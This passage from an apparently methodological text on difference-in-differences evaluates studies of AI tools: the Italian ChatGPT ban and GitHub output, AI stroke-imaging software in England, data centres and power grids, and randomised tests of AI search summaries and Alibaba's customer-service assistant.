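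The type of outcome probably explains much of this. Uploads are counted per quarter, and their DiD estimate is only 1.4 times the synthetic DiD estimate. The figures for projects and accounts are cumulative totals that include ones nobody uses any more, and countries with many developers add more each quarter with or without ChatGPT. For these outcomes, the DiD estimates are 8 and 11 times the synthetic DiD estimates, which is consistent with a large differential trend.

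The result for uploads is also uncertain, even though the three methods agree more closely on it. Synthetic DiD's estimate of 646 is 87% of the baseline average, which is implausibly large for a newly released chatbot. All three methods also use the same 27 countries for comparison, so anything else that slowed coding there after late 2022 would raise all three estimates.

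## Access bans and rollouts that regions choose

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after responding to the regulator's objections. The ban is useful to researchers because a whole country lost access to an AI tool almost overnight, for a reason unrelated to how its workers were doing.

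The Italian regulator imposed the ban because of how OpenAI collected personal data, not because of a change in programmers' output, so there is no obvious reason why that output would have recovered or declined afterwards without the ban. Programmers also had no time to prepare, so anticipation is unlikely to have distorted the baseline. But only one country lost access, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that month would also affect the estimate. Standard errors that treat thousands of programmers as independent observations don't account for a shock to the whole country.

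### Three estimates of the same ban

Two research teams studied the ban using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published two versions of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code*, by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), used a longer period and a larger sample.

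| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 4,600 with a listed organisation | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Outcome | Any software release that day | Any coding output that day | Number of code changes, proposals and new projects per week |
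| Effect of the ban | −50% | +3%, not significant | −6.4% |

The 50% fall is based on very few releases. Developers published a release on only 2.4% of days, and the sample included about 960 Italians with a listed organisation. Halving their release rate for two days means roughly two dozen fewer releases. The first version found no significant change in three broader measures of activity, or in any measure for developers without a listed organisation.

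The length of the study period can't be the main reason the results disagree. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the 2024 version found no overall effect because a few days are too short to capture how software development works. But their own weekly estimates show a 7.9% fall in the ban's first week, which includes all four post-ban days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

The choice of outcome may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure scores a developer who uploads one change the same as one who uploads 50, while Bonabi and colleagues count every change. If developers worked on as many days as before but did less on each, only the count would fall. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried the logarithm of each developer's output and again found no significant overall change, but logarithms give less weight to the most active developers than a count does.

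Sampling noise could also explain part of the gap. The 95% interval in the 2024 version runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise, and the interval for Bonabi and colleagues' first-week estimate runs from a 14% fall to a 1% fall. A fall of 1% to 4% would fit both, although the outcomes aren't strictly comparable.

The results for newer developers are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that developers who had joined GitHub since 2017 became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code. Bonabi and colleagues found a 15% fall in productivity among the newest quarter of users and no significant change in the middle half.

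### Easter as a rival explanation

The gain among newer developers may have more to do with Easter than with ChatGPT. The four days after the ban were the Monday to Thursday before Good Friday. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the same week of 2022, when there was no ban and no ChatGPT:

| Newer developers in Italy | Change in the chance of producing output on a given day | Standard error |
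|---|---|---|
| Week before Easter 2023, with the ban | +1.9 points | 1.1 |
| Week before Easter 2022, no ban | +1.6 points | 1.7 |

They find the 2022 result reassuring because it isn't significant. But it is nearly as large as the 2023 result, and it comes from a sample less than half the size. Italian developers may slow down less before Easter than developers elsewhere.

The study's measure of quality, the share of a developer's code proposals that project owners accepted, has a similar problem. That share rose by 1.2 points for newer developers during the ban. But when Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test that moved the start of the ban a week earlier, it fell by 0.6 points. The week after the placebo date is also the week before the real ban, so the baseline may have been unusually low. If so, a return to normal could explain about half the apparent improvement.

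The estimates also depend on a separate linear trend for Italy, fitted to just eight working days. Without this trend, the overall increase in output roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 points, and becomes statistically significant. Removing the trend also almost eliminates the only significant overall decline in the 2024 version, which was in how often developers resolved reported problems.

### What the end of the ban adds

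Bonabi and colleagues report that none of their pre-ban coefficients is significant, but the coefficients drift downwards. Relative to the comparison countries, Italian productivity was 6% to 7% higher in the first two weeks of the study than in the last week before the ban. A straight line fitted to all eight pre-ban weeks predicts that productivity would have been about 6.5% lower during the ban period even without the ban, which would explain the entire estimated loss.

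But the same line predicts that productivity would have been about 11% lower after access returned, whereas it was within 1% of its pre-ban average. A steady decline would not have reversed when the ban ended, so this recovery is the strongest evidence in the study. An ordinary rollout, in which nobody later loses the tool, doesn't allow this check.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The 6.4% figure comes from comparing the ban period with all eight weeks before it. If the comparison uses only the last four of those weeks, when the gap between countries was fairly stable, the loss is about 4%.

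Productivity fell by 7.9 points in the first week of the ban, while the largest weekly change before the ban was 5.3 points. Under Rambachan and Roth's relative-magnitudes limit, the first week's loss therefore holds at M̄ = 1, leaving sampling noise aside. The average loss over all four weeks fails at about M̄ = 0.36.

Bonabi and colleagues have a weaker result for knowledge sharing, which covers code reviews, problem reports and discussions. They write that access to ChatGPT increases it by 9.6%, but this figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access in both periods. During the ban, knowledge sharing fell by 2.8%, which was not statistically significant. The later rise could be a delayed response to regaining ChatGPT, as they suggest, but it could equally be a differential trend.

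### VPNs and substitute tools

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with other EU countries using a synthetic control method. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point index, then returned towards normal over the next three days. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. Neither figure measures how many people used these tools to reach ChatGPT.

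VPN use dilutes the measured effect of a ban, much as low uptake dilutes the effect of a rollout. If a fifth of users kept access through a VPN and lost nothing, a measured loss of 6.4% would mean an 8% loss for everyone else. Both teams therefore argue that VPN use makes their estimates too small.

However, finding and setting up a VPN also takes time. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested in the first version of their paper that this lost time caused the whole fall in releases. A ban could then reduce output for a few days even if ChatGPT made nobody more productive, so VPN use can bias the estimated value of ChatGPT in either direction.

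As a check, Bonabi and colleagues re-estimated the effects using only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people were using VPNs, and found similar results. But the surge in searches happened that week, so their check can't rule out VPN use or the disruption it caused.

People could also have switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Those dates make it unlikely that many Italians switched to either without a VPN.

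GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, remained available during the ban. If developers switched to it, the ban should have hurt less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a loss of 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in unsupported ones. They conclude that developers didn't switch on a meaningful scale, but the smaller loss in supported languages is consistent with switching, and the difference is too imprecise to settle the question. Either way, the estimates capture only the effect of losing ChatGPT while Copilot was still available.

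### AI scan-reading in English hospitals

To adopt AI, a hospital usually has to decide it wants the software, connect it to its scanners and train staff. A hospital that manages all this may also be improving in other ways.

Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, studied software that helps doctors read brain scans. They measured the share of stroke patients who received a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. The evaluation team chose 26 hospitals in four regional networks to cover a range of urban and rural settings, and compared them with England's other 81 stroke hospitals.

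| | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy rate, evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.3 points |
| Thrombectomy rate, other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 point |
| Evaluation hospitals using AI | 0% | 100% | |
| Other hospitals using AI, by the end of the period | 6% | 69% | |

NHS England's announcement of the results, *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), highlights the doubling at the evaluation hospitals. Subtracting the percentage-point increase elsewhere leaves an effect of 1.3 points. If the evaluation hospitals' rate would instead have grown by the same percentage as the others' without AI, it would have reached 3.7%, and the effect would be 0.9 points. Nagaratnam and colleagues use odds ratios, which give similar results to percentage growth here. The odds of a thrombectomy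 grew 1.24 times as much at the evaluation hospitals as elsewhere (95% interval 1.08 to 1.43).

The article plots monthly rates, but the estimate compares just two periods that start three years apart. If the rate at the evaluation hospitals had already been growing about 7% a year faster than elsewhere, that alone would produce the ratio of 1.24.

The most plausible rival trend is growth in thrombectomy services. Over these years, doctors began to use thrombectomy for more severe strokes and for patients who arrived later. Hospitals in networks that were ready to expand would have benefited more from this change, even without AI. Nagaratnam and colleagues acknowledge that the sites weren't chosen at random and that they can't separate the software's effect from that of the improvements in staff awareness and workflow that came with it.

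Most of the comparison hospitals also adopted AI, which biases the estimate in the other direction if the software works. By the end of the study, AI use had risen by 100 percentage points at the evaluation hospitals and by 63 points elsewhere, a difference of 37 points. If AI use explained the whole 1.3-point difference in thrombectomy rates, going from no AI to full adoption would add 1.3/0.37, or 3.5 points, which is more than the evaluation hospitals' entire increase of 2.3 points. The other hospitals adopted gradually, so their average use was below 69% and the implied effect should be smaller. Even so, the calculation suggests that the evaluation hospitals had other advantages.

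At the evaluation hospitals, doctors used AI for 54% of patients after January 2022. These patients' odds of a thrombectomy were 1.57 times those of the other patients after adjusting for differences such as age and stroke severity, and 1.29 times with a different adjustment method. Nagaratnam and colleagues argue that the choice of hospitals can't explain this. How doctors chose patients might still explain it, because doctors at some hospitals had to send scans to the software themselves and may have been more likely to do so when they already suspected a treatable clot.

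*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the typical time from scan to the start of a thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 after a Swedish region introduced the same software. The study had no comparison region, so other improvements may explain some of the fall.

Later English data won't provide a clean comparison either, because NHS England says all stroke centres received AI tools in summer 2024.

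The likely problem in policing is timing, because a city may buy facial recognition after an unusually violent year, much as the tax office bought its software after a year of delays. In local labour markets, lasting growth is more likely to be the problem, because employers may adopt AI first where they are expanding and struggling to hire.

### Data centres and local power grids

Sometimes the date of an AI event has little to do with local conditions, but which places it affects depends on them. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses releases of major AI models as such events to study how AI affects the US power grid. The treated areas are near data centres linked to the company releasing the model, and the comparison areas have no AI data centres or are affected at a very different time.

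Golden and colleagues estimate that after a release, the average customer in a treated area has about 1.5 to 2 power cuts a year instead of 1. They also estimate that each fossil-fuel generator within 20 miles of an AI data centre produces an extra 5.2 megawatt-hours per hour. They combine these generation estimates with a model of electricity supply to estimate wholesale price increases of up to 25% in the worst-affected zone of PJM, the largest US grid operator. Any bias in the generation estimates therefore also affects the price estimates.

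An AI company is unlikely to time a model's release to suit the grid in one county, but it chooses where to build data centres. It probably looks for available land, cheap power and room to expand, all of which are related to how local electricity demand is changing. Other data centre operators are likely to look for the same things, so demand could grow faster in these areas even between releases.

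Pre-trends are hard to interpret in this design. In the months before a release, generators near the data centres were already producing an extra 6.3 megawatt-hours per hour. Golden and colleagues attribute this to training the model, which uses a lot of power. That is reasonable, but in an ordinary DiD study, the same coefficient would be a warning. Training dates and locations can help separate the two explanations, but Golden and colleagues had exact dates and locations for only four models.

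The formal test doesn't reject parallel trends for power demand (p = 0.32), though some samples failed it before Golden and colleagues matched treated areas with similar comparison areas. They also excluded observations without comparable earlier trends, so passing the test is weak evidence of parallel trends.

Two results count against a steady upward drift. The estimate after a release is smaller than the one before it, whereas such a drift would make it larger. Golden and colleagues also found no effect when they assigned random release dates to the treated areas, although a steady drift should have produced false effects at those dates too. They also tried random locations, but those wouldn't share whatever attracts data centres, so that check provides little evidence about the choice of sites.

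Golden and colleagues found that power quality got worse after model releases near data centres without on-site generation but improved near those with it. They suggest that on-site generators absorb spikes in demand. This could reduce the harm to zero, but it wouldn't explain an improvement unless the generators also, for example, supported the local grid. Alternatively, companies may have built the data centres with generators in places where the grid was already improving.

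### Why a ban says little about a gradual rollout

A surprise ban gives a more believable comparison than a rollout that regions choose, because the reason for the ban was unrelated to local trends. Holidays or other events in the same week can still distort the results, as the Easter comparison shows.

But even a perfect estimate of a ban's effect may be a poor guide to the effect of a rollout. In the earlier example, the listing tool's effect grows by 1 listing per seller each quarter. If a regulator bans the tool after four quarters, each seller immediately loses about 4 listings. In a region that first gets the tool, each seller gains only 1 listing in the first quarter. Reversing the sign of the ban's effect to estimate the rollout's early benefit would overstate it fourfold.

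The loss from a ban could also be larger or smaller than the gain it removes. Sellers who have forgotten how to write listings might do worse than if they had never had the tool, while sellers who learned from it would keep some of the benefit. Bonabi and colleagues find that the newest developers' productivity was still 8.5% below its earlier level after ChatGPT returned, though this is significant only at the 10% level. If the ban disrupted their work for that long, part of the loss during the ban came from the interruption itself.

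Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks, only four months after its release. Many people had barely begun using it, and employers had little time to change jobs, training or hiring in response. A gradual rollout gives employers more time, but the comparison regions then have to stay on parallel trends for that longer period.

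## Randomised rollouts as a check

If a supplier draws the launch order at random, neither its commercial plans nor a region's recent bad luck can affect which regions go first. The differential trend is therefore zero on average across all possible orders, though it may not be zero in the order actually drawn.

Suppose the marketplace draws two of four regions to get its listing tool first. Without the tool, listings per seller would rise over the summer by 10 in North, 7 in South, 13 in East and 2 in West. There are six possible draws:

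| Regions that go first | Their average rise without the tool | Average rise in the other two | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, South | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1 |
| North, East | 11.5 | 4.5 | +7 |
| North, West | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| South, East | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| South, West | 4.5 | 11.5 | −7 |
| East, West | 7.5 | 8.5 | −1 |

The six values of δ average zero. But if the tool really adds 2 listings, the DiD estimate could range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 9, depending on the draw.

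More regions make a bad draw less likely. When half the regions get the tool first, the standard deviation of δ across draws is 2s/√N, where N is the number of regions and s is the standard deviation of their changes without the tool. Here s is 4.7, so with four regions the standard deviation of δ is also 4.7. With 50 equally varied regions it would be 1.3. The marketplace would need about 170 regions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2. Adding sellers within each region wouldn't help, because the variation is between regions.

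### Random launch dates

In a stepped-wedge design, which medical researchers use in clinical trials, every region eventually gets the treatment, and each one starts at a randomly assigned time.

Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that when launch dates are random and there is no anticipation, the ordinary two-way fixed-effects regression is unbiased for a weighted average of the effects of having started by a given date instead of never starting. They also show that the usual standard errors, clustered by region, tend to be too large when there are many regions, which makes inference conservative.

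However, randomising the rollout dates doesn't prevent the negative weights described earlier. In the example where a useful tool appeared to do nothing, the regression would still give zero if the other region had been chosen by coin toss to go first. A randomised stepped-wedge study therefore also needs an estimator that doesn't use already-treated regions as comparisons.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show how to get more precise results from random dates. With two periods, their estimator has the same form as lagged-outcome adjustment, which subtracts β times the gap before the launch from the gap after it. A wrong β no longer causes bias, because a random order makes the gap before the launch zero on average. The choice of β affects only precision. DiD sets β to 1, while a comparison of outcomes after the launch alone sets it to 0.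 If outcomes vary equally in both periods, the best β is the correlation between a region's earlier and later outcomes:

| Correlation | Standard error of DiD | Standard error with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

The standard errors are given as multiples of the standard error from comparing only post-launch outcomes. When past outcomes predict later ones poorly, DiD is less precise than that comparison.

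Roth and Sant'Anna apply their method to a training programme that Chicago gave its police officers in random order. The original study had found large falls in complaints and use of force, but a statistical error had inflated them. After the correction, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method showed no significant effect on complaints, though it couldn't rule out a fall of up to 33%. Roth and Sant'Anna's estimator, whose standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller, also showed no significant effect and ruled out any fall larger than 13%. But the data cover nearly all of the city's officers, and a study of a few regions couldn't estimate β nearly as well.

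Launch dates can also be close to random even if nobody randomises them. Roth and Sant'Anna cite a study of US social security offices in which some characteristics predicted whether an office closed, but none consistently predicted when it closed. If technical delays made an AI product's launch dates similarly haphazard, researchers could restrict the comparison to regions that eventually got the product.

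### How few regions are too few?

With few regions, researchers can use a randomisation test. They assume the tool had no effect anywhere and recalculate the estimate for every assignment the draw could have produced. The one-sided p-value is the share of assignments that give an estimate at least as large as the actual one.

If three of four regions go first, there are four possible assignments, one for each region that could be left waiting. The actual assignment is always one of the four, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/4, even if listings rose tenfold wherever the tool arrived. If five of ten regions go first, there are 252 possible assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

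| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four regions go first | 4 | 0.25 |
| Three of six | 20 | 0.05 |
| Five of ten | 252 | 0.004 |
| Four regions, each starting on a different date | 24 | 0.04 |
| Five matched pairs, one region from each | 32 | 0.03 |

Giving four regions different start dates is an easy way to raise the number of possible assignments from 4 to 24. But the p-value reaches its minimum only if the actual order gives a larger estimate than every other order.

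An ordinary regression on the same four regions could give a much smaller p-value, but only if it ignored region-wide shocks. The randomisation test is not justified if the supplier chose the order instead of randomising it, because the possible orders were then not equally likely.

### Matched pairs and spillovers

The marketplace can avoid the worst draws by pairing regions that it expects to grow at similar rates, then tossing a coin within each pair. If it pairs North with East and South with West, the possible values of δ are −4, −1, +1 and +4. The draws with an error of 7 can no longer happen, because they put both fast-growing regions in the same group. Pairing also reduces the number of possible assignments, from 252 to 32 with ten regions.

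Neighbouring regions often make good pairs because they have similar economies, but they are also more likely to share customers. Suppose the listing tool raises sales by 5 per seller in North, and 3 of those sales come at the expense of South's sellers. South's sales fall by 3 per seller, and DiD gives an effect of 8 per seller. If both regions had the tool, neither would gain at the other's expense, and sales would rise by only 2 per seller.

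*When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) uses the term "global treatment effect" for the effect of treating a whole market compared with treating nobody. A supplier or government usually wants to know this effect before a full launch. Random assignment doesn't remove the error from spillovers, because North's sellers would take South's customers even if a coin flip had decided which region was treated. Athey and Imbens's results assume no spillovers.

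Spillovers can also make an effect look too small, for example if South's sellers copy the style of North's AI-written listings. Researchers can reduce both problems by using larger regions or leaving a gap between them, but then they have fewer regions to randomise.

### Why random order is rare

Randomising the rollout order costs a supplier money if its most profitable market has to wait. The product may also not be ready for some regions, because it handles their language badly or doesn't yet comply with local law. Governments find it hard to explain to a region with long hospital queues that it lost a lottery. Ferraro and Miranda (2017), in *Panel Data Designs and Estimators as Substitutes for Randomized Controlled Trials*, note that experiments are rare in the evaluation of public programmes.

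A partial lottery avoids some of these objections. The supplier can launch first in the regions it considers essential, set aside regions that aren't ready, and randomise the launch order of the rest. The randomised comparison then covers only the regions in the lottery.

If some regions are more likely than others to be assigned the AI tool, the analysis has to account for this. *The Washington Post* had a similar problem when it tested an AI search feature before launch. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers, of whom 10,922 saw AI answers above the normal search results. The proportion who saw AI answers changed from day to day, so the fair comparison is between readers who entered the test on the same day.

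The test ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The two groups differed slightly but significantly in their earlier characteristics, although adjusting for these hardly changed the results. The test period included the US presidential election. If the newspaper had given AI answers to more readers in election week, a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of AI with the effect of interest in the election. Similarly, if large markets are more likely to get an early launch, researchers should compare large markets with each other.

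### An experiment on AI Overviews

People are much easier to randomise than regions, and researchers can sometimes randomise them without the supplier's help. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a browser extension that removes AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries, and moves the other results up to fill the space.

Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Their preregistered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), was for about 1,500. For two weeks, 396 participants saw Google as usual and 374 saw it without AI summaries. A Chrome extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many of those 295 dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

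The two main groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced a summary for about 42% of them.

| | Summary visible | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, if Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, if it didn't | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without any such click, if Google produced a summary | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% when they appeared. Participants didn't search more often to make up for it, and clicks on adverts didn't change. In a later version, which PPC Land dates to June 2026, the reduction is 39.8%.

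Searches without a summary are a useful check because the extension changed nothing in them. The difference of 0.03 clicks in those searches isn't significant. If it did arise because the group without summaries generally clicks more, subtracting it would lower the estimated reduction from 38% to about 34%.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies the same product with observational data. It uses DiD to compare traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the corresponding articles in other languages. Agarwal and Sen point out that this design can't fully rule out other shocks to English-language traffic in the same period. For example, English speakers may have taken up chatbots faster.

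It would be natural to use the experiment to check the Wikipedia study, but the two measure different things:

| | Experiment | Wikipedia study |
|---|---|---|
| People | Active desktop Chrome users in the US | Anyone reading the articles, on any device |
| Outcome | Clicks per search to all outside websites | Traffic to one website |
| Exposure | Searches for which Google produced a summary | All traffic to English articles, including readers who saw no summary |
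| Period | January and February 2026 | Around the US launch in May 2024 |

The difference in exposure alone could produce a large gap between two correct estimates. If clicks fall by 38% on 42% of searches, total clicks from Google fall by about 16%. A website that gets half its visits from Google would then lose about 8% of its total traffic. A DiD estimate of 8% and an experimental estimate of 38% could therefore both be right, and identical estimates would be a reason to suspect an error.

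Google could run a proper test by hiding the summaries from a random share of users in a country where they have just launched. Researchers could then compare the effect on those users' visits to Wikipedia with a DiD estimate for the same country and weeks.

### Alibaba's experiment and what it leaves out

Alibaba randomised access to its AI assistant for customer service by worker. *Generative AI in Action* covers 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, of whom 2,895 had access for four weeks from 23 January 2024. The assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

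Access reduced the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% on average and the length of chats by 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effects of using suggestions are roughly four times those of having access to them.

Among agents with access, the average chat became 5% shorter, from 534 seconds to 508, but the estimated effect of access, based on comparison with the control group, is only 1.1%. The two figures use different averages, but most of the fall would probably have happened without access. Most agents were four or five months into the job, so many were presumably still getting faster with practice.

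Comparing agents who used the assistant with those who didn't would have been misleading too, because agents with lower ratings and longer chats used it more. The same problem arises when regions adopt AI because they are doing badly.

But an experiment on individual workers can't measure effects that reach everyone. The agents with access made up only about 8% of the platform's official agents, so they could hardly affect how long customers waited. If every agent had the assistant, queues might shorten, and Alibaba might hire fewer people or give each agent more chats. The rule for matching customers to agents also stayed the same during the experiment, but a company might change it after a full launch.

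Even if such changes had happened during the experiment, they would have affected agents with and without access, so the comparison would have cancelled them out. An estimate from a regional rollout can include them, because a whole local workforce changes at once. Alibaba gave all agents the assistant the day after the experiment ended, which left no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects.

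### How close does DiD come to experimental results?

Researchers can measure DiD's error by comparing its estimate with one from a randomised experiment. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) describes this method, called a within-study comparison. Researchers keep the experiment's treated group, replace its randomised control group with people from outside the experiment, and estimate the effect again using DiD. The difference between the two estimates is DiD's error, apart from sampling noise.

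The economist Robert LaLonde devised this approach in 1986, using a US job-training experiment, and found that the non-experimental methods of the time did badly. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) reviews the four decades since and concludes that newer methods sometimes match experimental results.

For example, the DiD estimate for job training in an earlier section was $3,621, about twice the experimental result of $1,794. *Covariates in Difference-in-Differences*, a tutorial using an experimental benchmark of the same size, gets estimates between $1,711 and $1,993 by letting workers' characteristics predict how their earnings would have grown without training. Adding the same characteristics to a two-way fixed-effects regression as ordinary controls doesn't bring the estimate this close to the benchmark. A researcher without the experimental result would find it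 harder to know which estimate to trust.

Other comparisons are more encouraging. In *The validity of causal claims with repeated measures designs*, Anglin, Wong and colleagues (2023) checked DiD estimates against an experiment with Medicaid patients in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey. Across several comparison groups and outcomes, the average error was less than 0.01 standard deviations. Models that also adjusted for earlier trends had slightly larger errors and were less precise than ordinary DiD.

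*Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 studies of a method related to DiD that also models each group's earlier trend. The average error was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the individual studies' errors were within 0.10.

An error of 0.10 standard deviations is small for many social programmes, equivalent to moving an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But it could be as large as the whole effect of an AI product. Ghose Chowdhury's range for how much changing a recommendation system affects clicks starts at 0.10.

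Pre-trends predicted the errors in some comparisons but not in others. In Anglin and colleagues' study, comparison groups with visibly parallel trends gave smaller errors. *The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design* made three comparisons with randomised trials in education and found no bias where the difference in earlier trends was clear and easy to model, but mixed results where it was volatile. In the job-training data, the pre-trend test did not predict the large error.

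Ferraro and Miranda found that fixed-effects regressions did not reproduce the results of a randomised environmental programme on their own, but did when combined with matching. Wichman and Ferraro (2016), in *A Cautionary Tale on Using Panel Data Estimators to Measure Program Impacts*, found that the same combination failed to reproduce the results of an experiment with messages that encouraged people to save water, even though the groups had parallel trends beforehand and similar characteristics. Adding comparison units that looked more like the treated group than the original ones did could even increase the error.
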